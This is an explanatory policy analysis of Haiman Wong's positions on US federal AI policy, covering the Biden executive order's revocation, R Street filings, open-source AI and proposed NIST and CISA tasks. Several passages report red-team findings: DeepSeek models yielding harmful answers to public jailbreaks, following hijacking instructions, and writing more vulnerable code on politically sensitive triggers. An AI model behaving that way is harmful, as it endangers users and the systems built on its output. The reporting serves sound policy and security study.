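# Haiman Wong on US federal AI policy, from the Biden executive order to the AI Action Plan

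## Haiman Wong and the revocation of the Biden order

Haiman Wong is a cybersecurity and AI policy analyst. According to her CV, on file with a House of Representatives committee since March 2026, she worked at the financial company Northern Trust from June 2021 to March 2023. She began in cyber threat intelligence, briefing executives on state and criminal hackers. She then moved into data science and used language-processing software to turn more than 1.5 million security logs into material for incident responders. In November 2023 she joined the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. By July 2026 the institute's profile page, *Haiman Wong*, listed her as a former resident fellow.

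The R Street Institute is a nonprofit that promotes free markets and "limited, effective government". In cybersecurity, it favors policies that improve security with as little regulation of industry as possible, according to *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump's Second Administration* (2025), which Wong wrote with Brandon Pugh, then policy director of the institute's cybersecurity team. Wong's papers still propose many tasks for federal agencies, but the tasks that affect private companies mostly result in voluntary guidance.

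President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, assigned safety and security tasks across the government and imposed reporting requirements on some AI developers. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and Wong and Pugh welcomed the revocation that March. In May, Wong asked the Trump administration to continue work that federal agencies had begun in response to the order, which at first seems inconsistent with welcoming its revocation.

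### What the Biden order required

According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the Biden order had more than 100 provisions with deadlines. They covered subjects from visas to the labour market. Dougall and Ostrowski note in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) that most of the security provisions are in section 4, the longest in the order.

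Section 4.2 was the compulsory part of the order. According to the Federal Register text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry in an emergency. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

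Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report very large computing clusters. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Section 4.2 did not require developers to get government permission to train or release a model.

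Biden's order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes mostly voluntary technical standards, 270 days to publish guidelines for safe and secure AI. The stated aim was to promote standards that industry would agree on. The guidelines were to include a supplement on generative AI to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide of January 2023, and a supplement on AI to its Secure Software Development Framework. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-team testing and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities.

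The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. Under section 4.3, the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector had to assess the risks of AI in that sector every year, with CISA's director looking at risks that cut across sectors. The department had to incorporate NIST's framework into its safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, set up an advisory board, and run a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

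Section 4.3 also gave White House officials 240 days from the completion of those infrastructure guidelines to coordinate steps for agencies to mandate them, in whole or in part. Voluntary guidance could therefore have become regulation. A fair assessment of the complaint that the order was heavy-handed has to include this provision, even though most of those around it call for studies, pilots and advice.

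### The revocation and the order that followed

Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in a document that cancelled many of Biden's actions. The CounselStack text of the US Code identifies that document as Executive Order 14148. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), the Biden administration had already reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025.

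On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. Section 5 required senior officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's Executive Order 14110 and identify anything that conflicted, or might conflict, with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those items. The order named only two documents for revision, both White House budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

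Revoking the order ended its directives but did not automatically cancel the work already produced under them. A reporting duty that existed only because the president had ordered it lost its basis, while a technical guide that NIST had already published remained available unless someone objected to it. ARI, an advocacy group, therefore expected the finished work to survive and judged the unfinished work more at risk.

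Critics of the revocation included Frazier (2025), who wrote in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that it reversed the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models, the most capable systems at the time. Alondra Nelson, who helped write the Biden order, told Axios (2025) that a repeal "with no thoughtful replacement" was self-defeating and would leave Americans exposed to AI's harms.

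### The "heavy-handed" verdict and what came before it

Wong and Pugh welcomed the revocation of the Biden order in the R Street Institute's comments on the AI Action Plan (2025), which they filed with the White House science office on March 15, 2025. The office had asked the public for advice on the coming plan. They wrote that the order had "imposed heavy-handed regulations on private-sector AI advancement" and that its rescission marked a return to openness. They also praised Executive Order 14179 for sparing private investment needless compliance costs.

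Wong and Pugh did not say which clause was heavy-handed. Their filing gives only general reasons, scattered through advice on other matters. They argue that adversaries will misuse AI whatever rules the United States adopts, so a cautious country limits itself. Broad restrictions can also cover tools that defenders rely on, such as the machine-learning products that have long detected unusual network activity. They also distinguish AI security, which they regard as a foundation for innovation, from "AI safety", a label they think has often been used to justify overly restrictive policies.

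These arguments apply only partly to Executive Order 14110. The worry about defensive tools is reasonable for badly drafted rules, but section 4.3 of the order directed two departments to use AI for cyber defence. The distinction between safety and security also does not separate the order's good parts from its bad ones. For example, developers had to report how they protected model weights from theft, which is clearly a matter of AI security.

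For support, Wong and Pugh cited Trump's order and an article that Pugh had written with another R Street colleague, Amy Chang, the day after Biden signed his order. That article, *Cybersecurity Implications of the White House's AI Executive Order* (Pugh and Chang, 2023), was much milder than the filing. Pugh and Chang called NIST "a proven leader" and welcomed further standards from it, provided that NIST developed them collaboratively and kept them voluntary. They also saw the Homeland Security work as a valuable source of good practice for companies.

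Their doubts centered on compulsion and did not amount to a call for repeal. They wanted close scrutiny of the use of the Defense Production Act, and asked which developers would have to report, what penalties they would face and who would see the information. They warned that a government with its own record of security lapses would be collecting sensitive details about how companies protect their models. They also thought deadlines of 90 to 240 days invited hasty decisions, and cautioned agencies against reading the order as a "blank check".

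Wong's own writing from 2024 is closer in tone to that article than to the later filing. In May 2024, she and other members of an R Street working group published *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance*, which criticized the lack of agreement on how to audit AI systems or measure their security. It urged support for the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body of companies, universities and other groups that NIST had convened to develop tests and guidelines, saying its work "should be encouraged and appropriately funded". Wong was the sole author of *US May Be Losing the Race for Global AI Leadership* (Wong, 2024), published that September in the trade publication Dark Reading. She pointed to more than 38,000 Chinese patents on generative AI between 2014 and 2023, and asked Washington to put research effort into clearer definitions, a science of measuring AI that NIST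 would help to lead, and standards reflecting American values such as transparency and accountability.

Neither article mentions the Biden order. Nor does the priorities paper that Wong and Pugh published on January 6, 2025, two weeks before the revocation, although repeal was already a Republican campaign promise. The harsh adjective came later, in a letter to the administration that had revoked the order. Such letters usually open with praise for the recipient, so one sentence from this one shouldn't be given too much weight.

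R Street's developed case against the order came from Adam Thierer, a colleague of Wong's who works on technology and innovation. In *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess*, Thierer (2025) argued that Biden had exceeded his legal powers and had treated a 1950s statute meant to encourage production as authority to regulate algorithms. His objection was as much constitutional as economic. Wong cited the article in May 2025 when she commended the administration for removing regulatory obstacles, but the citation is weak evidence that she shares his whole argument.

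How much the order burdened companies is open to dispute. When it came out, CSET knew of no model that had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, and the policy database AGORA classifies the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. But developers were using more computing power every year, so the reporting requirement would have covered more of them over time, and CSET's researchers found the cloud provisions more aggressive than they had expected. "Heavy-handed" therefore fits the order's possible later effects better than its effects on companies in the first months.

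### Keeping the work, dropping the order

On May 29, 2025, Wong answered another White House request for advice, this time on a national plan for AI research. As the sole signatory of the R Street Institute's comments (2025), she asked the government to keep working on AI evaluations and security standards, and to prioritize earlier work of this kind, including the consortium's guidelines for red-teaming and capability evaluations. She also asked researchers to build on a NIST guide, SP 800-218A, when addressing threats to the software supply chain.

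That guide came directly from the Biden order. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, quote the clause in section 4.1 that called for an AI supplement to the software framework and state that their document is that supplement. Among other things, they tell developers to store model weights with the same protection as source code. Use of the guide is voluntary outside government, and they describe it as a starting point for users to adapt to their own risks. Wong paired it with a second NIST guide, on supply chains in general, which was published in 2022, before the order.

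The consortium's origins are more mixed. Executive Order 14110 does not name it, but NIST (2023) announced it three days after Biden signed the order, as part of the agency's response. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), says that the project supports the tasks set by the order, but also ties it to plans NIST had made for its earlier risk framework and cites existing statutes as its legal authority. The consortium was therefore able to continue after the order was revoked.

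The consortium's work was nevertheless closely connected to Biden's order. In both May 2024 and May 2025, Wong described that work with the same quotation about guidelines for red-teaming, evaluations and watermarks. The quotation comes from a sentence in NIST's launch statement, which VentureBeat reported at the time. That sentence introduces the guidelines as priority actions from Biden's "landmark Executive Order", and Wong's quotation starts just after that phrase.

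Wong's positions can be read as consistent, in that she objects to government orders that bind companies and favours government expertise that helps them. On that reading, the reporting duties, the cloud rules and the plan to mandate infrastructure guidelines deserved to go, while NIST's guides and the consortium deserved to stay, almost regardless of which president asked for them. Her proposals repeatedly use the word "voluntary" before and after the revocation, and Pugh and Chang had made much the same distinction in 2023. Her experience also supports this reading. Commenting on a later Trump order on cybersecurity, in a news report that the R Street Institute reproduced, Wong said that compliance and spending "don't automatically translate to improved resilience", and traced the conviction to her time in incident response. Executive Order 14179 also left room for this distinction, since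 it told officials to discard only what stood in the way of the new policy.

This is the most natural reading and probably the right one, but it leaves gaps. Wong and Pugh judged the order as a whole and gave it no credit for the parts that Wong wanted to keep. The voluntary guide existed by the summer of 2024 because a president had set NIST a deadline, and in their own filings they ask another president to direct NIST and CISA in much the same way. They therefore cannot be objecting to executive direction as such. Thierer can be, because he wanted Congress to authorise the AI Safety Institute, the consortium's parent body, before the institute went any further. In the May filing, Wong asks for the consortium's work to continue and does not address the question of authority.

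A harder problem is that the order linked its voluntary and compulsory parts. NIST would write guidelines for red-team tests, and developers of the largest models would have to report the results of tests based on them. Without the reporting requirement, a company can follow the best available method, find something alarming and tell nobody in government. Throughout the texts from 2024 and 2025, Wong calls for better measurement but does not explain how officials would learn the results.

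Later policy offers a partial answer that suits Wong's outlook. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, kept some of its earlier work and cited Trump's order and the Action Plan as grounds for it. In June a new executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mehta and Williams (2026) point out in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that most of the major American developers had already agreed to government testing for national security risks. As long as the companies keep agreeing, officials may well learn as much this way as they would have from the reports that section 4.2 of the Biden order made compulsory.

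## What Wong and Pugh asked of the AI Action Plan

Work on the AI Action Plan began with the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on February 6 on behalf of the White House science office. Officials invited anyone to suggest "concrete AI policy actions", on subjects from chips and energy to privacy and export controls, in at most 15 pages and by March 15. They also described Biden's order as a set of burdensome requirements that had hampered private innovation, a criticism Wong and Pugh repeated when they called the order heavy-handed.

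Officials asked each institution for a single response, but the R Street Institute sent two. Wong and Pugh signed one for the cybersecurity team and confined it to privacy and cybersecurity. Adam Thierer wrote the other, the institute's general comments on innovation and governance. Thierer wanted Congress to override state AI laws or, failing that, to impose a "learning period moratorium" on new AI regulation at every level of government. He also covered skilled immigration, electricity supply and export controls. Both filings discuss open-source AI and privacy, but only Thierer proposed the moratorium.

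### The argument for voluntary guidance

In the filing from the R Street Institute's cybersecurity team, Wong and Pugh first note that AI helps both sides in a cyberattack. Defenders can use it to cut the analysis of an incident from minutes to milliseconds, and attackers can exploit the same tools. As evidence, Wong and Pugh cite hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, who had used generative AI to translate technical papers, help with coding and research ways to hide processes on a computer.

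Wong and Pugh then give two reasons, which also underlie their criticism of the Biden order: adversaries will misuse AI whatever the United States forbids, and broad restrictions, such as limits on AI in critical infrastructure, could accidentally restrict defensive tools. They conclude that the government should focus on threats backed by evidence, such as data breaches and attacks on AI models, and address them mainly through voluntary guidance from NIST and CISA.

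The claim about adversaries is weaker than it looks. The hacker example comes from OpenAI, which had found the groups using its own services. An American company can close such accounts, and American rules could require it to look for them. The claim is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Wong had written in *DeepSeek's cybersecurity failures expose a bigger risk*, an R Street Institute commentary of February 4, 2025, that once a developer releases such a model, restrictions inside the United States have little effect on its use elsewhere.

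Even then, the argument counts only against rules meant to restrain adversaries. If a power company has to test an AI system before connecting it to the grid, the test protects the grid whatever China does. Wong and Pugh object to such requirements for a different reason, which is that they turn into paperwork. They wanted each industry's security framework to serve as a practical roadmap rather than as one of many "compliance exercises".

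Wong drew on the same objection when she said of Trump's June 2025 cybersecurity order that compliance does not guarantee resilience. In comments that the R Street Institute reproduced, she added that any improvement would "depend heavily on the success of the implementation". She praised the order for directing NIST to set up an industry consortium and for telling agencies to include flaws in AI software in their routine work on vulnerabilities and incidents.

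Her point about compliance is sound, since a company can pass an audit and still be easy to break into. But a company can also ignore a voluntary checklist, or work through it just as mechanically. Wong and Pugh's best answer is that many smaller organizations lack the expertise to test AI systems and would welcome a ready-made toolkit. That answer doesn't address organizations that would rather not spend money on security.

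### Safety and security

Wong and Pugh support their distinction between AI security and "AI safety" with a speech that Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris in February 2025. Vance said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). In the R Street Institute filing, Wong and Pugh write that these remarks "distinguish between excessive precaution and the imperative of AI security".

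Vance did not draw that distinction. In the passage they quote, he offers building as the alternative to worrying about safety. Later in the speech he promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to block authoritarian governments from using stolen AI for surveillance and military intelligence. Those promises give their reading some support. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) records that he also said concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". But he worried mostly about who gets hold of the technology, and much less about how well a model withstands attack.

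Other R Street staff took the speech more literally. On the day Vance gave it, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called it a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precautionary regulation. Wong and Pugh may have had a tactical reason for reading it more generously, since officials are more likely to support security work if they are told it was their idea.

The distinction helps when it directs attention to specific engineering problems, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It is much harder to apply to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its built-in restrictions. Wong and Pugh class jailbreaking as a security failure, but the harm comes from what the model then produces. Wong's own commentary on DeepSeek lists malware scripts, phishing templates and instructions for incendiary devices. Preventing a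 model from giving such help is a central aim of AI safety, and a model with no restrictions would be at least as dangerous without being jailbroken.

Wong and Pugh also asked the United States to promote its security standards abroad and counter foreign "AI safety" measures that restrict innovation. Officials who followed that advice would still have to decide which requests a model should refuse, and they could not do so on security grounds alone.

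### Privacy

Wong and Pugh asked for binding privacy rules on companies. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and in their R Street Institute filing they counted about 20 state laws with varying requirements. They wanted the plan to endorse a single national standard with "strong preemption", which would override the state laws. Only Congress could enact the standard, so the plan could only support it. Companies would have one set of rules, and people in states without a privacy law would gain basic protection, but people in states with strict laws could lose some of theirs. Wong and Pugh did not say how strong the national standard should be, but they recommended taking inspiration from Texas and avoiding the European Union's approach.

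The law would also require companies to secure the data they hold. Existing duties apply only in particular sectors, so some holders of sensitive data probably protect it badly. Wong and Pugh add that China has an interest in stealing Americans' data and could use AI to identify possible intelligence assets from it. This is a good argument for a legal duty, but it fits poorly with their preference for voluntary guidance on AI security. If companies neglect data security when no law requires it, they may also neglect the security of their AI systems.

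Two of their conditions would limit the law's reach. They oppose rigid data-minimization rules, which restrict companies to the data they need for a particular purpose, because AI developers need more and better data. They do not discuss the risk that larger stores of data give thieves more to steal. They also want no AI-specific provisions, arguing that privacy rules should cover all technologies. That would keep the law from quickly becoming outdated. But a law that dealt only with how companies collect and share data could miss harms that AI makes much easier, such as their own example of AI identifying intelligence assets.

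Wong and Pugh also wanted the government to encourage privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations learn from data without exposing it. They suggested grants, research funding and training, along with legal protection for companies that adopt the technologies in good faith.

Federated learning is one of these technologies. Wong explains it in *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a study she wrote alone for the R Street Institute, published in April 2025. Her example is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. To improve the keyboard's word predictions, Google trains a model on each phone, using what the owner types. The phone sends back only the resulting changes to the model, and a central system combines the changes from many phones. The typed text stays on the phone, so anyone who breaks into the central system does not find a store of everyone's messages.

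Wong also writes that a malicious participant in federated learning can send corrupted changes that degrade the shared model, and that the coordination can be too expensive for small organizations. These problems complicate the offer of legal protection. A company might adopt federated learning sincerely but set it up badly, and its users would then have a weaker claim against it than if it had done nothing. Wong and Pugh do not define good faith or say who would judge it. A workable protection would need a minimum technical standard, which would bring back some of the compliance work they want to avoid.

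### Open-source AI

Wong and Pugh expected open-source AI to rival or surpass proprietary systems. They valued it because startups and researchers can build on shared models instead of starting from scratch. *Open-Source AI in America*, a July 2025 R Street Institute explainer that lists Wong as its contact, adds that China is releasing open models as "a calculated move" to spread its technology, standards and values. On this view, if American developers held back, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models.

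In their March filing, Wong and Pugh made three proposals on open-source AI: secure deployment instead of blanket bans, a voluntary security checklist, and risk-based protection from lawsuits. The checklist would cover testing before release, openness about a model's origins, and extra safeguards for uses such as critical infrastructure. They offered the checklist as an alternative to licensing or certification.

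Wong's April study for the R Street Institute shows why such guidance could help. In March 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI programs. The flaw exposed thousands of companies and let the attackers steal credentials and take control of servers. The study also identifies the checklist's main weakness, which is that open-source projects often have no single body in charge of security, so it may be nobody's job to work through the list. Foreign developers have even less reason to follow American guidance, so someone in the United States has to test Chinese models after release. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* argued for keeping a narrow government role in assessing cybersecurity risks.

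The liability proposal would broadly protect developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, from lawsuits when someone else misuses their work. Small developers cannot easily afford to defend against such suits, and uncertainty about them could discourage people from sharing models at all. According to Wong's study, critics of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI developers' liability that the governor vetoed, similarly complained that it would burden small developers.

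Neither the filing nor the study specifies who would decide which models are low-risk, or how. Their examples of low risk are uses, such as education, but a developer who releases a general-purpose model does not control whether people build a tutor or a phishing tool from it. If protection depended on a model's intended use, developers could describe almost anything as educational. If it depended on capability, someone would have to test each model first, which starts to resemble the certification that Wong and Pugh reject. A shield could work better for small, specialized models, which have a narrow range of uses. For the most capable models, it would also remove some of the financial pressure to prevent misuse.

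The argument for the liability shield is thin. Wong and Pugh's footnotes for it point to Wong's commentary on DeepSeek, which does not discuss liability. The April study covers the proposal in one short paragraph and assigns the task to Congress.

### The DeepSeek example

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Wong and Pugh use R1 to show both the dangers of open models and a way to manage them. They mention its "leaked data and jailbreaking vulnerabilities" together, but the two problems have different causes. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025), the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that exposed chat histories and secret keys online. That leak came from how DeepSeek ran its own systems. A business that downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers avoids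 this problem because its prompts never reach DeepSeek, but it still faces the jailbreaking vulnerabilities, which are in the model itself.

In their R Street Institute filing, Wong and Pugh cite Microsoft as an example of safe use. They write that the company put R1 on isolated servers with strict access controls so that researchers could experiment without exposing sensitive data. They wanted the plan to promote similar methods, including air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Wong had called Microsoft's approach a "blueprint for secure deployment" in an earlier commentary.

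Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* describes an ordinary commercial service, with R1 as one of more than 1,800 models in the company's catalog. The safeguards included red-team testing and a content filter that customers could turn off, and a customer could get an access key in less than a minute. In a later post, Microsoft said that it had designed its hosting to keep customers' data inside its own cloud. It also treated DeepSeek's consumer app, which runs on DeepSeek's servers, as a separate product that businesses might want to block. The example therefore shows that Americans can use a Chinese model without sending their data to China, but it is little evidence about air-gapping or whether the model's answers are trustworthy.

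Later tests bear on that last question. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of several DeepSeek models, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The testers ran the models themselves instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. With publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reported that an updated version of R1 was also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack it during a task.

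Isolation limits the damage a hijacked model can do, but it cannot correct what the model writes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that R1 produced more vulnerable code when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The increase was up to 50 percent, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs*, which traced the cause to the model's weights. A programmer who copies such code into a product carries the flaw out of the isolated environment. Secure deployment therefore requires checking a model's output as well as its connections.

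The tests are not evidence against open models in general, because the American systems CAISI used for comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. This suggests that a developer's care in training matters more than whether it releases the weights.

### Restrictions without a ban

Wong and Pugh also asked the government to explore "necessary restrictions on foreign AI models like DeepSeek". They did not specify which restrictions they meant. The request seems to conflict with their advice against blanket bans, and with Wong's commentary, which called a ban on open models such as R1 "shortsighted" because Americans can study and use them too.

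The two positions are compatible if the restrictions apply to DeepSeek's own service and not to the downloadable model. Lawfare proposed such a rule, which would require users to run DeepSeek's models on locally controlled servers rather than through the company's own connection. That would stop the flow of data to China and still permit everything Microsoft did. Local hosting would not remove the risk of hidden behaviors embedded in a downloadable model, which Just Security warned about, so the government could also keep foreign models out of especially sensitive systems. Restricting downloads of the weights would be much harder to reconcile with Wong's reasoning, since she had argued that released models stay available worldwide whatever Washington does.

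None of these measures would stop an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately, and that problem has grown since the filing. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which NIST judged probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber capabilities similar to those of an American model released that February. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks. It added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

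The R Street Institute has kept to its position. *Model Panic*, which it published after GLM-5.2 appeared, argues that fear of open-source AI cedes ground to China. Restricting American open models would indeed not withdraw a Chinese one. But this also limits what Wong and Pugh's proposals can achieve, because secure deployment protects only the people who choose it. Against everyone else, the United States would have to rely on the other half of Wong and Pugh's advice, which was to use AI to strengthen its defenses.

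## The tasks Wong proposed for NIST, CISA and Congress

In four texts from the first half of 2025, Wong proposed tasks for NIST, CISA and Congress, which would do much of the work of strengthening American defenses. She wrote two of the texts with Brandon Pugh: the R Street Institute priorities paper of January and the March filing on the AI Action Plan. She alone signed the May filing on the national AI research plan.

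The fourth text, *The Rise of AI Agents* (2025), covers AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act with little human input. Wong wrote it with Tiffany Saade, a Stanford graduate student working as a volunteer, according to R Street Institute's *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing 'agentic' AI deployment risks*. Many of the tasks first appear in the January paper, usually in a single sentence, and the later texts give most of the reasons for them.

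### NIST: risk, measurement and research rules

Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organization decides in advance to accept when it deploys a system. Wong and other members of an R Street working group explained the idea in *Balancing Risk and Reward* (April 2024). An organization has to decide which risks are acceptable, who makes that decision, and how staff will assess a risk before accepting or reducing it. The group thought this exercise would also show where advice could replace regulation. In the same article, they credited Biden's order with extending the reach of NIST's risk framework, eleven months before Wong and Pugh called the order heavy-handed.

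In the January R Street Institute paper, Wong and Pugh asked NIST to set risk-tolerance parameters for federal agencies. By March they wanted the parameters to help private companies too. An organization adding AI to a critical system could use them to decide how much risk to accept and where to keep human oversight or older controls. Neither the January paper nor the March text gives an example of a parameter.

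Here is an example of such a decision, with invented numbers. A federal agency receives 10,000 security alerts a month, of which 50 are real attacks. It is considering an AI tool that dismisses harmless alerts and disconnects computers that appear compromised. Before any tests, the head of security decides that the tool may miss at most one attack a month and must never wrongly disconnect the servers that process benefit payments.

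In tests, the tool misses 4 percent of real attacks, or two a month, which is over the limit. The agency therefore has analysts recheck the dismissals the tool is least sure about, and they catch half of the missed attacks, enough to meet the limit. The tool may only recommend disconnecting a benefits server, and a person decides. It can disconnect an ordinary laptop on its own, because an employee can usually wait an hour to be reconnected.

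NIST could help with most of this by advising agencies to set limits before testing, listing the errors worth counting and suggesting which systems need a person's approval. It is less suited to choosing the limits, because whether one missed attack a month is acceptable depends on what the agency does, and someone there has to answer for the choice. Wong's working group had praised NIST's existing framework because organizations could adapt it to their own risks, so the parameters would probably work better as methods or ranges than as fixed numbers.

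The 4 percent figure is useful only if the agency can compare it with results for other tools. In her May filing for the R Street Institute, Wong argued that organizations evaluate AI systems inconsistently because they have no common security metrics, which can leave blind spots in their risk management. For example, one auditor might try 100 published jailbreaks on a model and find that five work. Another might write 100 new attacks for the same model and find that 60 work. Both reports would be accurate, but a buyer could not use them to compare the model with a competitor's. A common metric would specify the attacks, the number of attempts and what counts as success.

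In January Wong and Pugh asked NIST to develop metrics for data security, model protection and resistance to attack. In May Wong asked for the same three in the research plan, without assigning them to an agency. Audits under the voluntary standards she wanted would use common metrics but reflect each sector's needs, so a bank and a hospital might use the same test but require different scores. But developers can train a model to resist a published set of attacks, so someone would have to keep updating the tests. That requires permanent staff, which Wong does not discuss.

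In the January R Street Institute paper, Wong and Pugh wanted the White House to have agencies such as NIST and CISA jointly set standards for collecting, storing and handling training data, to prevent theft and tampering. The standards would cover both government and private companies. This proposal does not include the word "voluntary", though several neighboring ones do. If Wong and Pugh meant the standards to bind companies, they would have needed to identify a law that allowed it.

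Wong and Pugh also asked NIST and CISA to define what security researchers may do with AI. A researcher who attacks a company's model to find a weakness can look much like a criminal. Wong and Pugh argued in their March filing for the R Street Institute that clear guidelines would let researchers work "without fear of liability".

Guidelines alone could not achieve that, because neither NIST nor CISA decides whom prosecutors charge under anti-hacking laws or whom a company may sue. Their advice might help persuade a court that a researcher had acted reasonably, but firm protection would require a law or a promise from the company whose system the researcher tests. Wong and Pugh did not ask Congress for such a law.

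In the January paper, Wong and Pugh also wanted NIST to develop voluntary practices for openness and oversight in AI, and to work with CISA on a voluntary framework for state and local governments. The framework would cover both "security and safety concerns", although two months later they were suspicious of the safety label.

Wong and Saade also proposed guidelines on how people and AI agents should work together, which NIST would write with the Department of Labor and industry regulators. Each organization would decide when an agent may act alone, whether it may learn independently, when a person must supervise it and who is responsible if it fails. Wong and Saade recommended introducing agents gradually, limiting their permissions and using them to support human workers rather than replace them. Security guidance can do little to prevent replacement, since a company can run an agent securely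 and still use it to cut jobs.

### CISA: advice by sector and shared warnings

Wong and Pugh asked CISA to work with the agencies that oversee particular industries to write AI security frameworks for those industries. In the March R Street Institute filing, they named energy, finance and transportation as priorities and the Food and Drug Administration as a possible partner. To show why one framework would not suit every industry, they contrasted an AI system managing a power-grid substation with one analyzing medical records.

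In one sentence, they draw a useful contrast between AI that controls an electrical substation and AI that summarizes medical records. An attacker who took over the substation's system might cut off electricity almost at once. Operators would need firm limits on what the system can switch and a way to take manual control, because disconnecting it in a hurry could itself cause an outage. With medical records, the main dangers are that someone steals patients' data or alters it, leading a doctor to give the wrong treatment. A hospital would need strict access controls and a way to check the AI's summary against the original record. It could usually turn the system off and go back to reading the files.

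In the same filing, Wong and Pugh asked CISA for voluntary guidelines on particular uses of AI, to help people tell likely risks from hype. They also recommended wider use of digital twins, virtual models that let defenders simulate an attack. A hospital with a digital twin might then have to consult CISA's health framework, its advice on digital twins, NIST's risk-tolerance parameters and, if it also used agents, the guidelines on those. Small organizations, which Wong and Pugh especially wanted to help, would have the least time to reconcile this advice.

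For AI agents, Wong and Saade wanted CISA to work with regulators and industry to expand the forums in which organizations warn one another about threats. Members would share anonymized incident reports and the results of red-team tests on their agents. If one company found that a malicious email could hijack its agent, others could check theirs before attackers reached them. CISA would also help produce free tools for testing agents. Respondents to NIST's request for comments on agent security also wanted the government to facilitate information sharing, as Riggs, Hamin and colleagues found in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026).

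Anonymity would encourage companies to report, but it could make the reports less useful. Other defenders would want to know which model the agent ran on, which tools it could use and how the attacker got in, but a few such details could identify the company. Wong and Saade also wanted regulators to take part, and a bank may hesitate to describe a failure in front of its own supervisor. They did not say who would remove the identifying details or whether a regulator could use a report against the company that sent it. Detailed test results can also teach attackers how to repeat a successful attack.

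CISA's testing tools would also be similar to NIST's work on metrics, and NIST had already begun evaluating how attackers hijack agents. In the January R Street Institute paper, Wong and Pugh admitted that the roles of Congress, the agencies and the White House "overlap at times". Some overlap is reasonable, since NIST specializes in measurement and CISA works directly with infrastructure operators. But Wong and Pugh didn't name a lead agency for training data or the rules for researchers, so either agency could leave the work to the other.

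### Congress: aligning the cyber rules

The main legal change Wong and Pugh wanted from Congress in January was to cybersecurity rules in general. Many federal agencies require companies to report cyberattacks or meet security standards. Wong and Pugh argued that these requirements often duplicate one another and sometimes conflict, which takes security teams away from defense.

They wanted the government to decide what "harmonization", or aligning the rules, should achieve. It could set uniform baseline requirements or arrange reciprocity, in which one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has complied. Congress could then authorize a body such as the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) to bring independent regulators together and to establish and pilot common rules.

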